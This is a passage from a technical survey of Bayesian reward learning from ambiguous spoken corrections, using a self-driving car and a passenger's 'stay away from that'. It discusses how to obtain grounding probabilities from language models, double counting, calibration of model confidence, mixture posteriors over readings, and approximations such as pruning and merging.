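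A system can also have the model interpret the same remark many times and count how often each feature comes up. Poelitz and colleagues cite earlier work that first groups the answers by meaning, so that "the cone" and "that traffic cone" count as one reading. With 20 samples, the counts are coarse. The estimate for a reading with a true share of 70% has a standard error of 10 percentage points, and a reading with a 5% share fails to appear about a third of the time. The counts also depend on the sampling temperature, which sets how often the model departs from its most probable output. Abi Nader and colleagues used a temperature of 0.1 for the model that picks out the relevant features in QuickLAP. If a single token decided between two readings with odds of 70 to 30, sampling at 0.1 would change the odds to about 4,800 to 1.

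Reading the token probabilities avoids sampling. If the prompt numbers the features, the answer is a single token, and some providers report the probabilities of the alternative tokens. Poelitz and colleagues could get the 20 most probable tokens from GPT-4.1 but none from GPT-5 or GPT-5.5.

Asking the model for probabilities, sampling its answers and reading its token probabilities all give $p(z \mid u)$. *Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025; a thesis that builds on a 2024 workshop paper) obtains $p(u \mid z)$ instead. The system prompts a language model to role-play a person with a goal such as "I want cocoa" or "I want noodles", and adds up the log-probabilities the model assigns to the user's words. It repeats this for each goal and applies Bayes' rule. If the user says "I'd like something sweet", the cocoa goal gains probability because a person who wants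 cocoa is more likely to say that.

| Method | Returns | Model calls for six features and "none of these" | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for a distribution | $p(z \mid u)$ | 1 | Text output |
| Sample and count | $p(z \mid u)$ | 20 or more | Text output |
| Read token probabilities | $p(z \mid u)$ | 1 | Probabilities of alternative output tokens |
| Role-play and score | $p(u \mid z)$ | 7 | Probabilities of the user's own words |

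Role-play needs one model call per feature mask, which would mean 64 calls for the driving features. It also rules out most commercial models, which report probabilities only for text they generate, so Ma and colleagues used the open model Llama 3.

The method helps with two difficulties from the joint model. First, the prompt contains the conversation so far, so a repeated remark should be fairly probable whatever the passenger wants, and therefore add little evidence. Second, the method can allow for a goal that isn't listed. Ma and colleagues include an "Unspecified Goal", for which the model role-plays a person without any stated goal. If the listed goals are cocoa and noodles and the user asks for "something refreshing", the words are more probable from the person without a goal, and the system asks a language model to propose new goals. The model thus supplies the likelihood for the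 missing-feature hypothesis, so no engineer has to choose it by hand.

The method's weakness is that errors multiply from word to word. If one persona makes every word 10% more probable for reasons unrelated to its goal, a 30-word remark will favour that persona's goal by about 17 to 1.

Ma and colleagues tested the scoring step on multiple-choice questions. They had a model rephrase each of the five answers four times, which gave 20 candidate goals. They then checked whether the goal that best predicted the original correct answer was one of that answer's rephrasings. It was 94.4% of the time with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and 88.3% with a 70-billion-parameter one. Adding the Unspecified Goal lowered these figures by one or two points. Recognizing a paraphrase is much easier than interpreting "that", and the test measures only which goal ranks first, so it doesn't show whether the probabilities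 are accurate.

They also ran the whole system on shopping and household tasks with users simulated by a language model. Human raters preferred its results to those from a version that asked a language model for the most likely goal, but didn't clearly prefer them to results from a version that kept no list of goals and acted directly on the conversation. The test used only ten shopping profiles and five household ones, and ran each once.

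### Counting a correction twice

Suppose the passenger swerves away from the cone, through the puddle, while saying "stay away from that", and the swerve alone favours the cone over the puddle by 3 to 1. The car gives a language model the remark and a description of the swerve, and the model returns 80% for the cone, or odds of 4 to 1. If the car then multiplies these odds by the 3 to 1 from the swerve, they become 12 to 1, or 92%.

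The 80% already included the evidence from the swerve. Without the swerve, the words and the scene gave odds of only 4/3 to 1, so the car has counted the swerve twice and should have stopped at 80%. This error lowers the probability of the puddle reading from 20% to 8%. If the passenger did mean the puddle, averaging over the readings now gives less than half the protection it should.

The same mistake can happen with the scene. In the joint model, $p(z \mid c)$ might give the cone a high probability because the car is passing close to it. If the language model was given a description of the scene, its answer probably already reflects this, so multiplying that answer by $p(z \mid c)$ counts the scene twice.

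The car could stop multiplying and use the 80%, but it would then rely on the language model to weigh the steering correction properly. It could instead query the model with and without the remark and divide the first odds by the second. If the model returns 75% for the cone without the remark, the odds rise from 3 to 1 to 4 to 1 when the remark is included, so the remark multiplies them by 4/3. The car can combine that factor with its own estimate of the evidence from the swerve and the scene, but the factor is less precise than either of the rough probabilities used to calculate it.

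Role-play avoids the problem more cleanly. The prompt can describe the swerve, because the model scores the words of a passenger who has just swerved and means the cone. This gives $p(u \mid z, \text{swerve})$, the factor Bayes' rule requires after the swerve has been counted once.

### Whether QuickLAP does this

QuickLAP gives a language model two prompts for each remark, and both list how much the driver's correction changed each feature. The model identifies the relevant features in response to one prompt, and gives a shift in each weight and a confidence between 0 and 1 in response to the other. QuickLAP then combines the shift with the same feature changes in its update, so the correction affects the weights both directly and through the language model.

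The case for the defence is that this is what probability theory prescribes. Abi Nader and colleagues factorize the evidence as

$$P(\xi_H, l \mid \xi_R, \theta) = P(\xi_H \mid \xi_R, \theta)\; P(l \mid \xi_H, \xi_R, \theta)$$

where $\xi_R$ is the robot's route, $\xi_H$ is the corrected route and $l$ is the remark. This is the chain rule, so it holds even if the words depend heavily on the correction. The second factor is the probability of the words given the correction, and no one can judge what "stay away" conveys without knowing what the driver was doing. The language model should therefore see the correction. Abi Nader and colleagues also state that their design avoids double counting, but that claim concerns the list of relevant features, which affects the prior and not the likelihood.

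The factorization is sound, but the language model returns an estimate of how the weights should change given the words and the correction, which is closer to a posterior than to the second factor. QuickLAP treats this estimate as an independent noisy measurement of the change the driver wants, which assumes that errors in the estimate have nothing to do with the correction. But if the driver's hand slips and the car moves towards the cone, the feature changes are wrong, and the language model may return a wrong weight change because its input includes them.

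The prompt for the shift increases the risk by asking what change "would support this intervention", which invites the model to justify the swerve as well as interpret the words. It also lists the current weights, labeled as already updated for the physical correction. This could reduce the risk, because the model may suggest a smaller shift when it is shown a cone weight that has already risen.

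QuickLAP also caps the shift for each feature at five times the change the correction caused in that feature. In the running example, swerving from the close route to the wide one raises the cone feature by 0.4 and lowers the puddle feature by 0.6, so the shift can be at most 2 for the cone and 3 for the puddle. If the driver swerves and adds "and slow down" without braking, the cap keeps the speed weight's shift near zero. The cap prevents very large shifts, but it makes the language evidence depend even more on the correction.

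The simulations suggest that the language model passes on most of what the correction reveals. A variant that left the correction out of the update but kept it in the prompts had almost the same error as the full system (0.043 against 0.044 in a robot-arm task, and 0.202 against 0.206 in the most complicated driving scene). Any double counting of the correction, through both the prompts and the update, did little harm. But the test could hardly have detected such harm, because the simulated driver's corrections came from a planner that used the true weights, so they contained no mistakes to count twice, and the error measure ignores the overall size of the weights. QuickLAP also keeps a best estimate of the weights without an uncertainty that shrinks over time, so an oversized step doesn't make later remarks harder to learn from.

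A more direct test would pair a real correction with an irrelevant remark such as "nice weather". If the language model returned a positive shift for the cone, it could only have come from the correction. Abi Nader and colleagues ran the opposite test, leaving the correction out of the prompts. QuickLAP is therefore at real risk of double counting, but the size of the effect is unknown.

### Measuring calibration

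A system is calibrated if the readings it gives 70% turn out to be right about 70% of the time. To check this, someone has to record what each speaker meant. Two common scores then compare the system's belief $b_n$ about remark $n$ with the intended reading $z_n^*$:

$$\text{log loss} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_n \ln b_n(z_n^*), \qquad \text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_n \sum_z \big(b_n(z) - \mathbb{1}[z = z_n^*]\big)^2$$

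Lower is better for both log loss and the Brier score. Log loss depends only on the probability given to the intended reading, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. The Brier score depends on the whole distribution and can't exceed 2. Suppose the cone is the right reading in 80% of cases like the double-counting example. A car that stops at a probability of 80% for the cone has an average log loss of 0.50, and one that goes on to 92% has 0.58. Both cars make the same choices, so accuracy wouldn't reveal the difference.

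Researchers also report the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, they group answers by confidence and average the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. A system can have a low ECE even if its confidence doesn't separate good readings from bad ones. For example, a system that is right half the time and always reports 50% confidence has an ECE of zero.

### How well current models' confidence tracks reference

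The puzzle study by Poelitz and colleagues is the closest match to the car's problem because it concerns which of several things a person means. They compared three confidence signals for 554 placements by GPT-4.1, of which 53% were correct. The raw token probabilities averaged 97%, with an ECE of 0.44, so a car that used them as mixture weights would in effect update on a single parse. When asked for a distribution, the model gave an average confidence of 55%, with an ECE of 0.15. With either signal, a correct placement had higher confidence than an incorrect one only about 65% of the time, where chance would give 50%. On a harder subset of 228 turns from early in the games, the requested probabilities did no better than chance.

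They then varied the source of the ambiguity, using GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and measured uncertainty by entropy, which is 0 when the model is certain and about 3.2 when it spreads probability evenly over 24 pieces. When they made the instructions vaguer, in steps from a full description to "Place the next piece", GPT-4.1's accuracy fell by 21 points per step and its entropy rose by 0.31, as it should. When they kept the instruction the same and added similar pieces to the board, accuracy fell by 12 to 25 points per step, depending on the model and on whether it saw pictures or text, but entropy rose by only 0.05 to 0.19.

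The models didn't spread their probability over the similar pieces. With pictures, the top choice changed on 38% of turns when similar pieces replaced distinct ones, and 79% of those changes were to a similar piece. The probability of the top choice barely fell. The car could have the same problem when a cone is next to a puddle, because that ambiguity also comes from the scene. Most of the mixture's weight could then end up on the wrong component. The car has the advantage that its features are a short list in words. Replacing the pictures with text raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 53% to 66% and GPT-5's from 58% to 72%, though it made no significant difference for GPT-5.5.

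Average calibration error can also understate the error on the cases that matter. *Seeing Is Not Sharing* (2026) tested how well Qwen3-VL-8B, a small vision-language model, could judge whether two people discussing a route on different maps had established common ground. With both maps in view, the model's ECE was 0.17 overall but 0.40 on the cases where the two people had not established common ground. A system that asks for help when common ground is missing needs good calibration on those cases.

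Newer models won't necessarily solve this. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) scored the stated confidence of 15 models on 200 general questions. The most accurate model wasn't the best calibrated, and newer models weren't always better calibrated than older ones. This is weaker evidence than the puzzles, because the questions were multiple-choice and weren't about what a speaker was referring to.

### Recalibration and sets of readings

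If a system's probabilities are consistently too extreme, temperature scaling can correct them. It raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to add up to 1, with $T$ chosen to minimize log loss on labelled remarks. With $T = 2$, the double-counted 92% becomes 78%. Poelitz and colleagues needed $T = 16.5$ for GPT-4.1's token probabilities, which lowered the ECE from 0.44 to 0.16. But scaling can't change which reading is most probable, so it wouldn't have helped when the model preferred a similar piece.

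Training the model itself has a related limit. *VL-Calibration* (2026) trains vision-language models to report separate confidences for what they see and how they reason. According to *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026), this reduced the ECE of a 4-billion-parameter model from 0.43 to 0.12. However, the model's confidence became slightly less sensitive to the quality of its reasoning, and the test found confidence least sensitive to the visual part. The training therefore improved average calibration without making confidence depend more on whether the model had seen the scene correctly.

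Another option is to replace exact probabilities with a set of readings that contains the right one, say, 90% of the time. Conformal prediction, which Abi Nader and colleagues suggest as future work for QuickLAP, does this using remarks labelled with their intended meaning. With 99 such remarks, the threshold is the tenth-lowest probability the system gave to an intended reading. For a new remark, the system keeps every reading at or above that threshold. If the threshold is 0.15, the system keeps both readings when it gives the cone 80% and the puddle 20%, but only the cone when it gives them 92% and 8%. A system that always double-counts would have a different threshold, because its probabilities for the labelled remarks would contain the same mistake.

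The 90% guarantee holds even if the probabilities are badly calibrated, as long as new remarks come from the same source as the labelled ones. But it is an average over all remarks. If one remark in five is vague, the system could cover 97.5% of the clear remarks and only 60% of the vague ones and reach 90% overall. The mixture posterior also needs a weight for each meaning, and a set doesn't include weights.

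### MIGU, a working estimator for objects

In *MIGU*, Lu, Xiao and Hsu (2026) built a system that keeps a probability distribution over what a person might mean when they speak and point at the same time. It combines confidence scores from a vision-language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, with a geometric model of pointing.

Given the instruction and the scene, the vision-language model draws boxes around candidate objects or regions and gives each a confidence $c_h$ between 0 and 1. A segmentation model turns each box into an outline, and a depth camera converts the outline into a set of 3D points $\mathcal{X}_h$. The geometric part estimates how probable the observed pointing direction $g$ would be if the person meant a particular point $x$. It assumes that people misjudge the direction of a target by about 2.5 degrees and its distance by about 4%, and it works out how those errors affect the line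 from fingertip to target. It then adds the error in detecting the hand. The belief in candidate $h$ is

$$b(h) \propto c_h \max_{x \in \mathcal{X}_h} p(g \mid x)$$

The confidence acts as the prior, and the gesture supplies the likelihood. The method takes the maximum over each object's points, so it scores the object by the point that best fits the gesture. An exact Bayesian calculation would average over the points, so Lu and colleagues call the method "Bayes-inspired".

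The formula counts the gesture twice if the confidence scores already depend on it. Lu and colleagues assume they don't, but if the camera image shows the person's arm, the vision-language model may take the pointing into account. The effect is probably small, because the scores alone found the right object in only 46% of scenes.

The test used 100 real scenes, with targets from 0.2 to 3 metres away, in which the words, the gesture or both were ambiguous. MIGU chose the right target in 83. It was more accurate than all seven baselines, which included a purely geometric method, a trained neural network and three ways of prompting a vision-language model. LEGS-POMDP, an earlier system that combines language with a flat pointing cone, also produces probabilities, and MIGU's log loss was 22.5% lower and its Brier score 60.3% lower. Lu and colleagues also removed or replaced parts of their own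 system:

| Version of MIGU | Accuracy | Right target in top two | Log loss | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 83% | 95% | 1.17 | 0.25 |
| Pointing only | 51% | 76% | 1.37 | 0.49 |
| Vision-language scores only | 46% | 64% | 1.76 | 0.57 |
| Pointing scored by distance from a straight line | 76% | 89% | 2.91 | 0.40 |
| Candidates chosen by numbered marks on the image | 77% | 85% | 3.49 | 0.41 |
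| Candidates chosen by a grid on the image | 40% | 45% | 17.66 | 1.02 |

The version with numbered marks gets only six fewer scenes right than the full system, but its log loss is three times as high. Lu and colleagues suggest that marks and grids lose fine spatial detail. When that happens, the intended object may get almost no probability, which raises log loss sharply.

The full system seems to have a milder form of this problem. A log loss of 1.17 is high for a system that is right 83% of the time. Both figures would fit if, for example, the system gave the intended object a probability of 88% in the 83 correct scenes, 20% in 12 others and almost zero in the remaining 5, which would also give a Brier score of about 0.25. Other combinations are possible, but the intended object must have had very little probability in at least some of the misses, and averaging over readings can't protect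 against those errors.

Lu and colleagues didn't calibrate the confidence scores because they believed it would take a huge dataset, and they describe the scores as a relative prior. A relative prior is enough to rank candidates, but MIGU also uses its belief to decide whether to ask the person a question, and that decision depends on the actual probabilities. Before deciding, MIGU keeps the most probable candidates that together have at least 90% of the belief. Because this set isn't conformal, it contains the right target 90% of the time only if the belief is calibrated.

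There is some reason to doubt the scores. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026), a version of the same model gave itself an average 62% chance of success on open mathematical conjectures but succeeded on 10%. The study used only problems the model had rated at 50% or more, which exaggerates the gap, and proving theorems is very different from finding a bottle. Still, calibration may be easier than Lu and colleagues suggest. Temperature scaling fits only one number, which probably takes a few hundred labelled scenes, fewer than the remarks Sumers and colleagues labelled for their shape game.

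MIGU also finds objects, whereas a reward learner needs features. When a passenger points at a cone, converting the object to a feature is easy, but it can change the answer. If two cones each have a probability of 30% and a puddle has 40%, the most probable object is the puddle, but the most probable feature is distance to cones, at 60%, provided the passenger means cones in general. Remarks such as "slow down" don't refer to an object. MIGU also assumes that the intended target is in the scene it has mapped, so it has no "none of these" option.

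## Updating the weights over every possible meaning

Suppose the car has good probabilities for what "stay away from that" refers to, 0.6 for the cone and 0.4 for the puddle. The exact update then takes little more work than updating on a single parse. The car runs the regression once for each reading, keeps every result, and assigns each result the probability of its reading.

The belief about the weights is now a mixture posterior, a set of Gaussians with one component per reading. Component $j$ has probability $w_j$, mean $\mu_j$ and covariance $\Sigma_j$. When a remark with sentiment $\zeta$ arrives, the car splits each component into one new component per candidate feature. If candidate $k$ has grounding probability $\pi_k$, and the list $f_k$ picks out that feature, the two regression equations give the new mean and covariance, and the new probability is

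$$w_{jk} \;\propto\; w_j\,\pi_k\;\mathcal{N}\!\left(\zeta;\; f_k^\top\mu_j,\; f_k^\top\Sigma_j f_k+\sigma^2\right)$$

The last factor is the predictive density, which measures how well component $j$ predicted the remark, assuming the remark was about feature $k$. Each reading's new probability is therefore its old probability times this density, rescaled so that all the probabilities add up to 1.

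The $\pi_k$ have to come from the words and the scene alone. If the language model is also given the current weights, as in QuickLAP, it may already assign a higher $\pi_k$ to readings that fit them, and the formula would then count that fit twice.

### One remark

As before, both weights start at mean 0 and variance 1, and the remark counts as +2 with noise variance 0.25. Because the weights still have the same distribution, the remark has the same density, 0.072, under both readings, and their probabilities stay at 0.6 and 0.4.

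| Reading | Probability | Cone weight, mean (variance) | Puddle weight, mean (variance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cone | 0.6 | 1.6 (0.2) | 0 (1) |
| Puddle | 0.4 | 0 (1) | 1.6 (0.2) |
| Both, averaged | 1 | 0.96 (1.13) | 0.64 (1.29) |

The means in the last row are 0.6 × 1.6 = 0.96 and 0.4 × 1.6 = 0.64. The variances are larger than the 1 the car started with, even though it has received information, because it now has to allow for two quite different possibilities and the gap between them adds to the variance. The car gives a 20% chance that the cone's weight is below zero, meaning that the passenger doesn't want distance from cones at all. Under the single-parse update, which gives means of 1.6 and 0, that chance is about 0.02%.

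The mixture also links the two weights. Within each reading they are independent and one of them has mean 0, so the average of their product is 0. The covariance is that average minus the product of the two means:

$$0 - 0.96 \times 0.64 \approx -0.61$$

A negative covariance means that if one weight is high, the other is probably low. Here it represents the car's belief that the passenger cares about the cone or the puddle, but probably not both. The single-parse belief has a covariance of zero, so it cannot represent this relationship.

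The link matters when the passenger speaks again. Suppose the passenger meant the puddle and now says "cones don't matter", which counts as an observation of 0 on the cone's weight. Under the cone reading, the predicted value was near 1.6, so the density at 0 is only 0.035. Under the puddle reading, the predicted value was near 0, and the density is 0.357. The probability of the cone reading therefore falls from 0.6 to 0.13. The mean of the cone's weight drops from 0.96 to 0.11, and the mean of the puddle's weight rises from 0.64 to 1.40, even though the passenger didn't mention puddles. If the car had already committed to the cone reading, it would learn nothing about the puddle from this remark.

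If the most likely reading is right, averaging over the possible meanings gives the cone a weight of 0.96 when it should be 1.6. With these mean weights, the wide and close routes both score 1.056, so the car would have to break the tie another way, perhaps by asking the speaker.

### "And" is not "or"

A simpler system could move both weights a little, but this may not give the same protection. Abi Nader and colleagues come close to this approach in QuickLAP. Their derivation begins with a mixture over feature masks, but once the language model returns a mask, they replace the mixture with the single component for that mask. In one of their examples, someone says "Stay away!" during a swerve that involves both a cone and a puddle, and the language model may mark both features as relevant, with moderate confidence and a cautious shift in the weights.

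Suppose this raises each weight by 0.8, which is not far from the mixture's 0.96 and 0.64. But a mask that marks both features means "the cone and the puddle". QuickLAP updates each weight separately, on the grounds that people often address features independently, as in "slow down and stay centered". That is reasonable when a remark covers two features, but when the remark is ambiguous, it loses the connection between the two weights. If the passenger later says "keep clear of the cone", QuickLAP leaves the puddle's weight at 0.8. In the mixture, the same remark raises the probability of the cone reading to 0.91, and the mean of the puddle's weight falls from 0.64 to 0.14.

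### A second ambiguous remark

A few streets later the car passes another cone, this time beside a parked car, and the passenger again says "stay away from that". Given the words and the scene, the cone and the parked car each have a probability of 0.5 of being what the passenger means. The weight on distance to other cars also starts at mean 0 and variance 1. Each remark has two candidate meanings, so the two remarks together have four joint readings, and the number multiplies with every further ambiguous remark.

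The predictive density matters most here. If the passenger meant the cone the first time, the cone's weight has mean 1.6 and variance 0.2. The predicted value of a second remark about the cone is then 1.6, with variance 0.2 + 0.25 = 0.45. The +2 is 0.6 standard deviations from that, so its density is 0.498. For a weight that no earlier remark has changed, the predicted value is 0 with variance 1.25, so +2 is 1.8 standard deviations away and its density is 0.072.

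| First remark, second remark | Probability before hearing +2 | Predictive density | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cone, cone | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 | 0.498 | 0.149 | 0.75 |
| Cone, parked car | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 | 0.072 | 0.022 | 0.11 |
| Puddle, cone | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 | 0.072 | 0.014 | 0.07 |
| Puddle, parked car | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 | 0.072 | 0.014 | 0.07 |

Adding the first two rows gives the probability that the first remark was about the cone, which has risen from 0.60 to 0.86 even though the second remark was ambiguous too. Adding the two rows in which the second remark was about the cone gives 0.82, up from 0.50. Each remark makes the other less ambiguous because the cone is the only candidate they share. If the candidates for the second remark had been the parked car and the lane markings, all four readings would have had a density of 0.072, and the probability that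 the first remark was about the cone would have stayed at 0.60.

The mean weights are now 1.62 for the cone, 0.23 for the puddle and 0.29 for the parked car. The puddle's weight has dropped from 0.64 because of a remark made when no puddle was in sight. The wide route is also ahead at the original construction site, by about 1.5 to 1.0.

This works only if the car stores the separate readings after each remark, because later evidence can't revise them if the car has kept only the averages.

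### How much to trust the agreement

The jump to 0.86 comes from a ratio of about seven to one between the two densities, and that ratio depends on settings an engineer chose. With the settings Sumers and colleagues used in the shape game (starting variance 25, noise variance 0.5), the same two ambiguous remarks, each scoring +13, would give a ratio of about 135 to one and raise the probability of the cone reading to 99%.

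The calculation is probably overconfident, because it assumes that two different features would both receive a score near +13 only by coincidence. Scores for ordinary remarks tend to be similar in size whatever the remark is about. The five sample remarks that Sumers and colleagues list have scores of +17, −10, +17, +13 and −16. The problem is worse in the cone example, because the software turns every "stay away" into +2. Two remarks may therefore match exactly because of how the software codes them, even if the passenger was talking about different things. A larger noise variance would reduce the overconfidence but wouldn't remove its cause.

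There is experimental evidence that overconfident components can spoil a mixture, but it comes from finding objects, not learning rewards. *Language as a Sensor* (Naveen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for a robot that hears something like "I left my backpack on the table" in a building with several tables. A language model lists the tables the speaker might mean and gives each a probability. For each table, a trained neural network then produces a Gaussian over where the backpack would be if the speaker meant that one. The sum of these Gaussians, weighted by the probabilities, has the same form as the mixture posterior, with locations in place of reward weights. The robot combines this sum with what its camera sees.

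Naveen and colleagues compared their network with three ways of getting the Gaussians from general-purpose AI models. All three could represent several tables at once, but their Gaussians were far too narrow. Even when given the correct table, one method had an average squared error 24 times what its stated uncertainty implied in familiar scenes and 57 times in new ones, with a few very bad cases contributing heavily. The researchers then ran each method in 44 simulated searches in which the camera saw the object at some point, and scored it by how much more probability it gave the true location than a uniform guess would, on a logarithmic scale. The camera alone scored −0.60. Adding any of the three overconfident methods lowered the score to between −1.85 and −6.22, and adding the trained network raised it to +3.77.

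Naveen and colleagues conclude that a robot with an overconfident language model would do better to ignore language. Their results support this only for searches in which the camera found the object. In the ten searches where it never did, the camera alone scored −5.20, and all three overconfident methods did somewhat better, though still worse than a uniform guess. Still, the general lesson for the car seems sound. Later evidence can hardly move a component that is both wrong and very narrow, and keeping several such components is not much better than keeping one.

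In their comparison, having a language model first list the candidates and then estimate a Gaussian for each also gave better calibration on ambiguous remarks than asking it for the whole mixture at once.

### When averaging over readings doesn't help

**Features that always occur together.** Suppose every cone on the passenger's usual route stands next to a puddle. If the words and the scene give each a probability of 0.5, every "stay away from that" supports both readings equally, and the cone reading is still at 0.5 after a hundred remarks. The mixture represents this uncertainty correctly, but probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 can make it overconfident. After one remark, the odds that the passenger means cones and not puddles are 1.5 to 1. After five remarks, the odds that all five were about cones, against all five being about puddles, are $1.5^5$, or 7.6 to 1. If the 0.6 comes from a bias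 in the language model, such as a tendency to rate cones as more dangerous than puddles, the car has counted one weak piece of evidence five times and learned nothing about the passenger.

Only a different kind of evidence, such as a cone without a puddle or a choice between the two, can separate the features. Lin and colleagues saw something like this in their flight-booking game, where the model that used only the flights people asked for improved more steadily from round to round than the one that used only what people said about their preferences. They attribute this to each new flight giving new information about all eight features.

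The car can become confident in the wrong meaning when the true one isn't among its candidates. If the passenger means a roadworker near the cone at both sites, and the car has no feature for roadworkers, the calculation above doesn't change, and the car again ends up 86% sure that the first remark was about the cone.

According to the abstract of *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020), tracking uncertainty fails in such cases because the robot works out which of its hypotheses is most likely to be right without checking whether any of them is. The paper proposes that the robot estimate how well its hypotheses can explain what the person did, and learn less when they explain it poorly. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018) reports that this kind of caution significantly reduced unintended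 learning from irrelevant physical corrections, while the robot learned just as well from relevant ones.

A "none of these" option in the mixture serves a similar purpose, but it would fail here because the cone fits the remarks too well.

Naveen and colleagues' system has the same limit. It still worked when 60% of the objects were removed from its map, as long as the object the speaker referred to remained, but it can't interpret the remark correctly if that object is missing. Naveen and colleagues suggest that a robot could watch for persistent disagreement between what it was told and what it sees, and then reinterpret the remark or ask.

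The update multiplies the densities of successive remarks, which is correct only if the remarks are independent given the weights and the readings. If a passenger says "stay away from that" twice in ten seconds because the car hasn't reacted, the exact update raises the probability of the cone reading from 0.60 to 0.67, even though the repetition adds no new evidence for that reading.

Naveen and colleagues make the same assumption, though their robot may hear the same description more than once. If a sentence gives one table a probability of 70% and another 30%, and the Gaussians have equal widths and are far apart, repeating the sentence would raise the first table's probability to 84%.

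The best measurement of how much the independence assumption can reduce accuracy comes from a study of physical corrections. In *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections*, Li, Canberk and colleagues (2021) had nine people correct two robot arms that were carrying a full grocery bag to the wrong place. People could push only one arm at a time, so they had to squeeze or stretch the bag a little to move it towards the right place, then move the other arm to restore its shape. The robot had to infer which of three sets of reward weights the person had in mind. When it treated each push as independent evidence, it was right 31% of the time, no better than guessing, because the first push looked like evidence that the person didn't care about the bag's shape. In some cases the correct weights started out as the most probable and became less probable as more corrections arrived.

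Li and colleagues instead scored the whole sequence of $K$ corrections together:

$$D = \sum_{t=1}^{K} \delta^{K-t} R_\theta(\xi_t) \;-\; \lambda \sum_{t=1}^{K} \lVert a_t \rVert^2$$

Here $\xi_t$ is the path after correction $t$, $a_t$ is the force the person applied, $\delta$ reduces the importance of earlier paths, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for effort. The probability of a set of weights depends on how close the person's $D$ came to the best $D$ achievable under those weights with $K$ corrections. This method was right 82% of the time, compared with 53% for looking only at the final path.

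The gap between 31% and 82% is probably not a guide to the size of the loss for speech. Li and colleagues chose a task in which a single correction was bound to be misleading, and their corrections complemented each other, whereas a repeated remark mostly duplicates the one before. For duplicates, the update should give both remarks the same grounding, so that the 0.6 counts once and stays at 0.6, and should treat their errors as correlated. With a correlation of 0.8, two remarks about the cone reduce the variance of its weight to 0.18, compared with 0.11 if their errors were independent and 0.2 after a single remark.

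The car would still have to recognize when the passenger repeats a phrase. The role-play scoring of Ma and colleagues should keep the probabilities of the readings from drifting in that case, but the regression would still shrink the variance a second time.

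## Faster approximations for live use

Keeping every reading soon becomes impractical. Six candidate features and ten ambiguous remarks give $6^{10}$, or about 60 million, joint readings. Storing a mean and a variance for each of the six weights in every reading would take nearly six gigabytes, and an eleventh remark would multiply that by six.

That count is a worst case, because the words and the scene usually leave only two or three plausible features. With two per remark, ten remarks have 1,024 readings, and the car can keep them all. If the software codes every "stay away" as +2, many readings also lead to the same belief, because the belief depends only on how many remarks a reading assigns to each feature. There are 3,003 ways to divide ten remarks among six features, and the car can merge readings that lead to the same belief by adding their probabilities, without losing accuracy.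 This merging doesn't work when remarks have different scores, as they did in the shape game, so a system that runs for hours still needs an approximation.

### Dropping unlikely readings

Pruning means keeping the most probable readings after each remark, deleting the rest and rescaling the probabilities. If the car keeps 100 readings, each new remark takes 600 regressions, no matter how many remarks came before it. Keeping only one reading is the same as the single-parse update.

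The two ambiguous remarks in the earlier example left four joint readings, with probabilities of 0.75, 0.11, 0.07 and 0.07. If the car keeps only the two most probable, it deletes every reading in which the first remark was about the puddle, and the probability that this remark was about the cone rises from 0.86 to 1. If the passenger then says "cones don't matter", the car has no reading left that would raise the puddle's weight.

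One remedy is to let deleted interpretations return. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent called GOOD that keeps a plain-language list of goals a user might have. After each round of dialogue, a language model proposes new or revised goals, and GOOD ranks the list and removes the least likely ones. A deleted goal can therefore come back if the user says something that suggests it again.

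GOOD's ranking is harder to use in a reward learner. In one version, a language model compares goals in pairs and picks the more likely one given the dialogue. A win adds two to a goal's win count, and a loss adds two to its loss count. If the model rates two goals equally, both get a win if they are likely and a loss if they are unlikely. GOOD then models each goal's true win rate with a Beta distribution and selects goals with a high mean and low variance. A goal's win rate isn't the probability that the goal is right, so the car couldn't use it as a mixture weight. The variance also shrinks as the language model makes more comparisons, even if the user has said nothing new.

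### Merging readings into one Gaussian

Merging replaces several readings with a single Gaussian that has the same overall mean and covariance:

$$\bar\mu = \sum_j w_j\,\mu_j, \qquad \bar\Sigma = \sum_j w_j\left[\Sigma_j + (\mu_j-\bar\mu)(\mu_j-\bar\mu)^\top\right]$$

The last term adds the spread between the readings to the uncertainty within each one. Probabilistic data association, a method from radar tracking, uses the same idea. When several blips arrive and it is unclear which came from the aircraft, the tracker updates the aircraft's estimated position once per blip and merges the results, weighting each by its probability. If the car merges after every remark, it runs six regressions per remark, however long it drives.

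After the first "stay away from that", the merged Gaussian has the values worked out earlier, with means of 0.96 for the cone weight and 0.64 for the puddle weight, and a covariance of −0.61. The mixture has two peaks, one near a cone weight of 1.6 and a puddle weight of 0, and the other near the reverse. The merged Gaussian has a single peak at its mean, which describes a passenger who cares moderately about both. The mixture's density there is only a third of its density at the cone peak.

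The merged Gaussian keeps the covariance, so it retains much of the information that the passenger meant one feature or the other. The table gives the mean weights after a second remark, depending on what the car kept after the first.

| Belief kept after "stay away from that" | Cone, then puddle, after "cones don't matter" | Cone, then puddle, after "keep clear of the cone" |
|---|---|---|
| Full mixture | 0.11, 1.40 | 1.76, 0.14 |
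| Merged Gaussian | 0.17, 1.07 | 1.81, 0.18 |
| Merged Gaussian without the covariance | 0.17, 0.64 | 1.81, 0.64 |
| Cone reading only | 0.89, 0 | 1.78, 0 |

Merging comes close to the full mixture when the second remark confirms the more likely reading, and does somewhat worse when the remark contradicts it. Without the covariance, the puddle's weight stays at 0.64 no matter what the passenger says about cones.

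The variance of a single Gaussian also can't depend on what the passenger says, so the variance of the puddle's weight is about 1.0 after either second remark. In the full mixture, it is about 0.6 after "cones don't matter", because that remark makes it almost certain that the passenger meant the puddle. It is about 1.1 after "keep clear of the cone", because that remark leaves the car with almost no information about puddles.

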